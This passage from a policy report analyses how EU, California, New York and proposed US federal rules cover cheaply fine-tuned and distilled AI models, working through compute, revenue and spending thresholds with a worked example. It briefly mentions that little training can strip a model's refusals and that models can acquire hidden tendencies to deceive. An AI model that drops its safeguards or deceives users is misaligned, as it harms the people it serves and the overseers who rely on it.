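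Many of these models will be well behind the frontier. David Sacks, a US investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, raised this objection to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP and warns that the proposed threshold would burden small developers and favour rich ones.

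The 10²⁶ threshold may be too high to cover some of the best models. Anthropic's statement is about models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", though a commenter in the LessWrong discussion notes that the company's largest models could still have used more compute. That would make the statement compatible with Sacks's figure. If the statement is right, a model can be among the most capable in the world and still not be a frontier model under California law.

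One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that the same number of operations yields more capability each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer in December 2026 could use about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The estimate is uncertain and is based on older models, but even a much slower pace would make a threshold set in 2023 out of date.

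The European Commission's guidelines contain an example of compute ranking models in the wrong order. To justify the 10²³ FLOP threshold, the Commission lists the training compute of eight unnamed small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³, just above it. The descriptions match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the smallest Qwen3 model. The model below the threshold is clearly stronger. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, their developers reported about 69% for Phi-3-mini and 53% for the Qwen model. Microsoft had trained Phi-3-mini on heavily filtered web text and synthetic data.

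Changing the threshold can't solve this for derived models. The example's total compute is at most about 2% higher than its base model's, so any threshold on total compute that covers the derived model will almost certainly cover the base model too, along with every lightly modified copy of it. Counting only the compute used by the derived model's developer would separate the two, but the example's fine-tuning took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover that would be about one-fiftieth of the one that already covered more than 200 models in 2025.

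### Whether a first filter is enough

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose paper aims to defend compute thresholds, describe four techniques that can give a developer more capability than the counted compute suggests: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model answers. The EU's rule on inherited weights covers part of this problem, but not distillation or the computation used to answer users after release.

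In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that thresholds based on a single model's training compute fit badly with how developers now build AI. They would regulate the largest AI companies instead of individual models. Epoch AI's estimates give some support to their criticism of compute thresholds. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, by putting more of its effort into post-training.

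The best-known defence is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. They want it used as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny through notification, evaluations and risk assessments. Compute suits that role because developers can measure it early and outsiders can check it, which is less true of most alternatives.

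The EU lets a developer whose model is above the compute threshold argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models, because the Commission can correct mistakes, although the developer has to prove its case and comply in the meantime, which takes time and money.

The defence is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss models, because a model that falls below the first filter never gets the closer look that could reveal the mistake. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ on the basis of its capabilities. California's law has no equivalent. While the bill was before the legislature, its sponsors narrowed it to exclude models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust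 a key definition by regulation (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The state may now be moving toward such legislation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If the legislature applied those standards to every developer, a derived model would have to meet them however little compute it used.

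## Rules written for modified and distilled models

Lawmakers and regulators have written rules specifically for models built from other models at least three times. The EU's rule is in use. California's governor vetoed that state's version in 2024, and New York repealed its version in March 2026, three months after adopting it. None of the three would have imposed duties on the developer of the example model.

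### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a developer can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that has happened. This matters because the Act's duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a downstream modifier, someone who changes another party's model, as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

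For an ordinary fine-tune, whether the rule applies depends on the number of training tokens. To reach the threshold, a modifier of the example's base model would have to train it on another 12 trillion tokens, 1,200 times as many as the 10 billion the example's developer used. Buying 12 trillion tokens of answers would cost $180 million at the example's price.

The Commission chose a relative test because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed FLOP threshold would more readily catch people who modify large models. But under a relative test, the longer the original developer trained the base model, the more compute a modifier can use on it without becoming a provider.

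A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the base is a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if not. Both fallbacks are usually stricter than the real threshold, because most models in each category took more compute than the category's minimum. Neither would apply to the example, because Alibaba has published its model's parameter and token counts. The table includes the lower one for comparison.

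| Test | Line in FLOP | Fine-tuning alone | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the base's compute | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 times too small | about 420 times too small |
| A third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 17 times too small | about 6 times too small |

As with the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, only compute that updates the model's parameters counts here. This excludes the compute used to generate the bought answers and the practice answers in reinforcement learning. If the practice answers counted, the highest estimate for the example's reinforcement learning would be 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about four times the lower fallback.

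A modifier who does cross the line has lighter duties than the original provider:

- It documents the modification, not the whole model, for regulators and for companies that build on the result.
- Its copyright policy and its public summary of training content need only cover the data it added.
- If it is based outside the EU, it appoints a representative there.

Releasing the model under a free and open-source licence removes the documentation and representative duties. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

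The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, and its Q&A page presents this as a benefit to innovation. The Q&A also describes the one-third test as if it were the whole rule, but in the guidelines it is only an indicator. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) stresses that the Commission will judge significant change case by case. The Commission could therefore argue that a cheap modification with a large effect on capability makes its developer a provider. It would probably have to make that argument before it could designate a derived model as a systemic risk, because the duties that follow from designation fall on a provider. Whether the argument would succeed is hard to predict, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) still lists the degree of change that creates a new general-purpose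 model among the Act's uncertainties.

The compute test also applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally the same model and the provider's duties continue. A start-up that did the same fine-tuning would have no provider duties for the result.

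The guidelines don't discuss chains of modifiers. If five companies in turn each added 20% of the original compute, the total would double without any of them using a third. A single modification can also carry a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without the modifier being presumed to be a provider. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier added 2 × 10²⁴, the total would exceed the threshold, but the modifier would have used less than a third of the original compute.

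A small company could become a model's provider without training anything. If the developer of a base model has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission treats whoever builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider. A developer choosing a base model therefore needs to check whether the licence excludes the EU.

### California's fixed line for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos note that President Biden's 2023 order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) addressed the question in detail. It defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. The bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million, as the developer of a new covered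 model with the full set of duties. At the example's chip prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million, so the number of operations was the harder condition to meet.

An earlier draft had used a relative test like the EU's, set at a quarter of the original compute. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post on the bill's amendments, that draft required developers to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the threshold. The fixed number made this disclosure unnecessary, though a modifier still had to know whether the base was a covered model.

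If a modification fell below the threshold, the original developer remained responsible. It had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Its safety testing had to cover what others could do by modifying the model, including using it to create another covered model. The bill, archived in full in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also required reasonable care to make harms traceable to the derivative that caused them. The duty to be able to shut models down covered only copies the developer controlled.

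A duty of care over derivatives makes sense for a closed model, where the original developer runs every fine-tuned copy on its own computers and can withdraw it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists a related option, requiring the original developer to prevent fine-tuning above a set amount of compute. Neither approach gives much control once the weights are public. The original developer can test for likely modifications before release but can't stop them afterwards, so the duty mainly gives it a reason to be cautious about publishing the weights at all.

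The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes nearly every fine-tune ever made and covers those costing between $10 million and roughly $42 million. The legislators presumably meant cheap fine-tunes to count as derivatives and remain the original developer's responsibility. On either reading, someone who fine-tuned a model cheaply had no duties of their own. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the law would not apply to anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, unless they trained a $100 million model or rented out a very large computer cluster.

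The example model falls outside the bill because its base took 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and wasn't a covered model. Even if the base had been covered, the fine-tuning used only about 1/16,000 of the compute needed to make the example's developer responsible. The four teachers wouldn't have changed this, because a derivative had to be a copy of a covered model, and a student trained on answers bought from a teacher isn't a copy of that teacher.

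### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

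The act also defined knowledge distillation, as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Because the definition includes output, it covers training on answers bought from a closed model. The capability requirement kept the clause from covering every model that had trained on a chatbot's text, but the act set no test for similarity or equivalence. Boizard and colleagues' best student model scored nearly eleven points below its teacher in mathematics, and a court could plausibly decide either way on whether that is similar. A student can also match its teacher in finance and be far behind in biology. If a student has several teachers, it isn't clear whether it has to resemble all of them or only one.

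The other words in the definition could matter as much. Reinforcement learning isn't usually classed as supervised learning, so a developer could argue that its model's capabilities came from reinforcement learning and not from distillation. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher. A developer who started from a very large open-weight model might produce a student larger than the closed model it learned from, and the clause wouldn't cover it.

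The example model would have had trouble meeting several of these conditions. Each teacher would have counted only if it passed 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 did not. A 32-billion-parameter student might also lack capabilities similar to its teachers'.

The cost condition is clearer. The act defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in a model's final training run, at average American cloud prices. In the example, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost about $196,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of the $5 million minimum. The $150,000 spent on answers probably wouldn't count, because it paid for the computation the teacher models used to generate them, not for the student's training run. Including it would raise the total only to about $346,000. Trial runs wouldn't count because they aren't the final run.

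The example would exceed $5 million only if the cost included the base model's pretraining, worth about $9.6 million. That is a strained reading of "final training run" when another company did the pretraining months or years earlier. If pretraining is excluded, a developer would have to spend $5 million on its own training to reach the threshold. At the example's prices, that buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about half the compute used to pretrain the base model. The EU's one-third threshold for the same model works out to only about $3.2 million.

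Even a distilled model that met every condition might have brought its developer no duties. The act placed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up spending $5 million on each distilled model would need about 20 of them to reach that total. The clause would mainly have extended the largest companies' safety duties to the smaller models they distil from their own flagship models. That would be useful, because those smaller models often have many users, but it wouldn't address small companies with cheap and capable models.

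### Why New York removed the clause

The main published criticism of the clause overlooks this last condition. In *New York's RAISE Act*, an alert for the law firm BurgherGray, Eden (2026) calls the clause a "knowledge distillation trap" for start-ups. Eden imagines a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols, review them every year, keep records for five years and report incidents. Eden argues that these duties suit a large enterprise, not an early-stage company, and that a $1 million fine could threaten the company's survival. But the imagined start-up has spent only a twentieth of the amount that would make it a large developer under the signed text. It also falls far short of the $500 million revenue test that Eden gives for large developers, which Hochul had negotiated but the legislature hadn't yet passed. The criticism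 would be fair if the law imposed its duties on everyone who trained a frontier model.

Hochul said she wanted to match California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* quotes the governor on creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Jones Walker, another law firm, reports that Hochul secured the legislature's agreement to replace the compute-cost tests with California's revenue test. The legislature did this by repealing the whole article and passing a new one. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it was signed, so the distillation clause was in force for about a week at most.

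Neither these documents nor the New York State Senate's replacement text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, explains why distillation in particular was dropped. The most likely explanation is that California's law contained no distillation concept, as DLA Piper (2025) had already pointed out. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as tracking California's. Complaints like Eden's may have contributed, but Eden's alert is dated 20 January, when the amending bill was already before the Senate. Jones Walker's summary of the planned changes, like Eden's, still included distilled models, which suggests that dropping them wasn't a prominent part of the deal.

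The replacement keeps one rule about modified models. A frontier developer that releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model must publish a new transparency report, and the largest developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. But, as in California, someone who downloads and modifies another company's model is not normally a frontier developer, so the rule doesn't apply.

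### Small changes and unknown teachers

A share of training compute measures how much work a modifier did, which is weak evidence of how much the model changed. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 roughly doubled its score on a mathematics exam after training on 1,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, those examples come to 10 million tokens per pass, while pretraining takes trillions. It can also take very little training to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which raises the risk without adding any capability. Conversely, a company that trained a base model on 12 trillion more tokens of text in a new language would become a provider under the EU's test even if the model were no more dangerous than before.

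Lowering the fraction wouldn't fix this. The Commission would have to cut it from one third to less than one 3,600th to cover the fine-tuning in the example, and then every company that used a similar amount of data to adapt the same model to its own paperwork would also become a provider.

New York's clause was closer to the real concern because it depended partly on the student's capabilities, but it also depended on facts about the teacher that are hard to establish. A regulator would have had to show which model supplied the answers, that this model was larger than the student, and that its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Frontier companies rarely publish any of these figures. The student's developer might not know them either, especially if it bought the answers through a reseller or downloaded a public collection of them.

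The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, because the teacher had to meet the first definition, with its 10²⁶ operations. If one company distilled a frontier model and published the result, a second company could train on the published model's answers without being covered, however capable its own model became. If a developer denied using a frontier model as a teacher, the regulator would have to prove otherwise from the student's behaviour or the teacher company's customer records.

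## Triggers based on the developer

A law can base a company's duties on its revenue and spending instead of on how its models were made. The regulator then doesn't need to trace teacher models or judge how far a fine-tune changed the base model. American lawmakers have started to use such tests, but so far only in addition to a compute threshold. The developer of the example model falls below both the financial and compute thresholds.

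### The $500 million revenue test

California's SB 53 has a revenue threshold for developers that meet its compute threshold. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure.

California's frontier AI law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

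Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities. But it measures last year's sales, which can be a poor indicator of what a company is building now. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and California would treat it as a small developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with a spending test, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals for the preceding 36 months and include those of affiliates.

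| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration |
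| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | A licensed outside organisation that continuously assesses the company's safety measures |

The spending test partly fixes the problem with revenue. A laboratory with modest sales and enormous costs moves up a tier, but one with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

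The developer of the example model spent around $350,000, not counting trial runs. It would have to build nearly 2,900 such models in three years to spend $1 billion. Even if trial runs made each model ten times as expensive, it would need nearly 300. The spending would also matter only if the developer had a model above 10²⁶ operations. The sponsors intended to leave such companies out. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill was aimed at a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem".

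The base model could change this. As in California, a start-up that modified an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would end up with a frontier model, but it is less clear that the start-up "has trained" it. If it has, it would have to provide transparency and incident reports, because the lowest tier has no minimum revenue. The bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could settle whether the start-up counts as having trained the model.

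The Under Secretary could also adjust the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. If a cheap derived model turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover its developer. The bill's emergency power wouldn't cover the model either if it was below 10²⁶ operations, because the Secretary of Commerce could use that power only to suspend frontier models that present an imminent catastrophic risk, and a model below that threshold isn't a frontier model.

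Trahan released a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it less prescriptive than two other bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. They also report that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. They don't discuss the revenue and spending tiers, so the July figures for those may be out of date.

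According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill doesn't override stronger state laws, which is its one important change for derived models. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, independent audits and incident reporting. It might therefore have blocked a state's rules for small developers of derived models without covering those developers itself. Under the revised bill, states could try to fill that gap.

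### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for company-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would replace the compute test with a trigger based on a company's own characteristics. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration.

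Their main reason is that many risks don't come from the properties of any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of their examples, a developer has a very capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with it. Examining each model separately could miss the danger of combining them.

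Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. American law regulates many financial firms according to characteristics such as size, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve individual products, which suits medicines because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading AI companies to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would have to update a trigger based on the developer less often.

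This approach deals well with models that a large company distils from its own. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024 alongside its larger reasoning model, o1. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in California's SB 1047. Under a spending test, OpenAI would be covered regardless of how much compute o1-mini took.

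Ball and Ramakrishnan also claim that a high enough threshold avoids burdening small companies and saves a regulator's few technical experts for the developers that matter most. That assumes dangerous capability stays expensive. They describe frontier systems as costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and coming from five to ten American firms. According to Caputo (2025), regulators could rely on this while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, because governments could see which companies were buying the necessary resources and roughly predict what their next models would do. Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending.

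Even so, there is a reasonable case for exempting the developer in the example. Most of its model's ability was already in the base model, which anyone could download, and the public experiments suggest that distillation adds only a few points to a strong model's scores. The exemption is harder to defend if private developers get much larger gains, or if the new training removes safeguards or improves a particular dangerous skill, and a spending test can't identify these cases.

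Spending tests also create problems near the threshold. A large company could pay an independent start-up to build a model, and the start-up's accounts might not count as the company's. If the test counts spending on safety research, a company just below $1 billion has a reason to cut that research to stay under the threshold. Casper and colleagues propose accounting rules meant to limit evasion and avoid discouraging safety research.

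### Three builders of the same model

Suppose a start-up, a large company and an anonymous group each build the example model, using the same base model, teachers and training. The start-up has no duties under the two state laws, the July version of the FRONTIER Act or a $1 billion spending test.

Whether the large company is covered depends on what else it has done. If it is a bank with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a frontier model, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't apply, because a company must be a frontier developer to count as a large frontier developer. A pure spending test would cover the bank only if it spent over $1 billion a year on developing general AI models.

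If the large company is a leading AI developer, it already has duties under all of these laws, but they may do little about this model. California requires transparency reports and safety frameworks for frontier models, and the example model used about 7% of the compute needed to qualify. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. Both use revenue or spending to decide how much a developer has to do, but use compute to decide which of its models the duties cover. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall into the same gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would close it only if legislators applied the duties, as well as the trigger, to the whole company.

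Company-based rules don't work on the anonymous group for a different reason, because it publishes the weights under a pseudonym and has no accounts a regulator could read. Even if a law covered every developer in the world regardless of size, the regulator would have nobody to inspect or fine.

### Rules for downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (March 2025), by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers who should be responsible when one company modifies another's model. It focuses mainly on the EU and the UK and compares three options: duties on the downstream developer, duties on the upstream developer, and no new regulation beyond voluntary guidance and clearer liability.

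They take the risk seriously, citing earlier research by Tom Davidson and colleagues on cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools. Most of these methods improved test performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

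Direct rules could make downstream developers test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report risks and incidents. Williams and colleagues would apply them only to a subset of developers, ideally those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, and they give several reasons to be cautious:

- There are a great many downstream developers. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face already hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.
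- They range from students to multinational companies, and regulation tends to cost small organisations proportionately more.
- Many know little about how the original model was built, and some can reach it only through its owner's service, so they may be unable to find or fix a problem.
- Verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible.

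The third reason is weaker for the developer in the example, because it has the weights and can test and retrain its model freely. But the developer still doesn't know everything that went into the base model or the teachers.

Duties on upstream developers would affect fewer and richer companies, which might have to build in stronger safeguards or restrict some kinds of modification. Williams and colleagues warn that these companies could become too restrictive with legitimate customers, and that no developer can predict every modification. A regulator might also be unable to intervene directly when the upstream safeguards fail.

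Distillation is also hard to cover, because the paper defines a downstream developer as someone who modifies another party's model, and buying answers from a teacher doesn't modify the teacher. In the example, Alibaba counts as the upstream developer because it made the base model, but the companies that sold the million answers don't, even though they supplied most of the new material. A student model trained from scratch on bought answers would have no upstream developer.

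The third and lightest option is for governments to publish good practice and clarify when someone harmed by a modified model can sue the company that modified it. Liability has the advantage of applying to developers of any size. But a start-up that could afford only $350,000 for a model probably couldn't pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't give it enough reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help, though insurers would need a way to judge the risk.

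Williams and colleagues recommend that governments start with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. Any regulation of upstream developers should include some protection against risky modifications. Governments should then monitor downstream developers, and be ready to add targeted duties if those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This approach seems sensible for an ordinary business that adapts a model to its own documents. But if a government waits for clear evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous, it can't withdraw the copies already downloaded.

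### Hosts, cloud companies and deployers

Other companies handle a derived model on its way to users, and a regulator can usually find them. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face could ask who is uploading a model and what it was built from, and remove it if a regulator finds it dangerous. They couldn't examine every model closely, because spending one hour on each of 900,000 models would take about 450 people a full year. A more practical rule would cover only models with more than a set number of downloads, which platforms already count, though many people would have the model by the time the rule applied.

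Removing a model from one host leaves every other copy in place. The law also limits hosts' liability. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most civil liability for what their users post, and a host would probably argue that this includes model weights. The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts until they know that material is illegal.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies, which rent out the chips used for training, verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Such a rule works best for pretraining, which needs thousands of chips in one place. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the example take about 98,000 GPU-hours, or around nine weeks on 64 chips, and many ordinary customers rent that much. A developer could also divide the work between providers.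 A provider would have to inspect its customers' data to tell distillation from, say, training a translation model, and many customers would refuse to allow that.

Cloud companies could do more after release, by refusing to run a model that a regulator had restricted. This would work for a very large model, but the example model has only 32 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, so people could run the model without a cloud company.

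Deployers, the businesses that use a model or build it into their products, are mostly identifiable and subject to local law. But they are badly placed to judge the risks that worry regulators of frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that during training a model acquires properties, such as a tendency to deceive, that its users generally can't detect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules on use can apply very broadly. HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, would have required companies other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected a person's access to jobs or services. Because the bill defined a decision so broadly, they argue, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media. A narrower duty, such as checking that a model's developer has published safety tests,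 would cost deployers less and give developers a commercial reason to test, but it would do nothing about someone who runs the model at home to plan an attack.

### Limits on controlling publication

A government has little direct power over a developer abroad. It can fine any local business the developer has and tell domestic hosts and deployers to stop hosting or using the model. Neither measure prevents the developer from publishing the model, and an anonymous group may have no local business to fine.

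Export controls don't fill the gap. Casper and colleagues note that the US government's 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion controlled exports of weights for systems whose development took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was far above the example's total, and the rule exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. American export regulations also generally exclude technology that anyone can obtain freely, so publishing weights can be easier than sending them privately to one foreign customer. The regulations control what leaves the US, so they don't protect against models that foreign groups publish.

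In the US, a law against publishing a model would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. Regulation is still possible, though. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

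Weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because people can't read billions of parameters to exchange ideas the way programmers read code. A government could also argue that it is restricting what a model does. But courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, could face that objection if it applied to open weights. A duty to test a model and report the results before publishing it would probably be easier to defend, if the government could not block the release.

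## What the record of open-weight releases shows

As far as outsiders can estimate, the leading open-weight models of 2025 all stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At least one of them matched a closed model that took a hundred times as much computation to train. The largest open-weight models of 2026 have probably crossed the threshold.

### Counting derived models

Most of the evidence on derived models comes from Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranges all 1.86 million models on the platform into family trees, using tags that uploaders add to each model's page. A tag names the parent model and the type of change: a fine-tune, a merge of several models, an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base) or a quantization (a copy with less precise numbers, to save memory). One IBM model had 146 descendants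 over five generations, so chains of modifiers already exist, though the European Commission's guidelines don't discuss them.

The tags' reliability depends on the uploaders' honesty and effort. A third of the models have no model card, the page that describes what a model is and how it behaves. A child model's card also tends to be shorter than its parent's, and its licence tends to be more permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms.

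Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, began with the 851,000 Hugging Face models that had at least 200 downloads, which account for 97.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's metadata often omits what a model was derived from, so they paid trained annotators to record this for the 2,875 models that had been among the most popular in any week since 2020. Those 2,875 models make up half of all downloads but less than 0.2% of the models on the platform. The study also found a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025.

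*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 well-known language models and counts the new models whose tags name one of them as the parent. The count excludes repackaged copies and models that almost nobody downloaded. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The method misses models fine-tuned from obscure fine-tunes, because their immediate parents aren't on the list, but a rise that large is unlikely to be an artefact. Any duty on the makers of base models would therefore depend heavily on one Chinese company, Qwen's developer.

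About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A 10-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, several times more than Qwen3's 36 trillion. Most of these downloads are therefore of models far below the threshold.

The largest omission in all three datasets is training on other models' outputs. Hugging Face's tags have no category for a teacher model. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 would be tagged as derived from Qwen, but readers wouldn't see that its reasoning examples came from Gemini unless someone had also listed the dataset and they knew its origin. Longpre and colleagues' annotators also looked at data sources, but they could only record what developers had disclosed. Models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022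 to 39% in 2025. Nobody can say what share of open models are distilled or which teacher models were used.

### Eight releases and the rules they would meet

The table below applies today's rules to eight releases, regardless of which rules were in force when each came out. Most of the compute figures are estimates by Epoch AI, and the scores without a percentage sign are from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the lags, which are the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. "General-purpose" means above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

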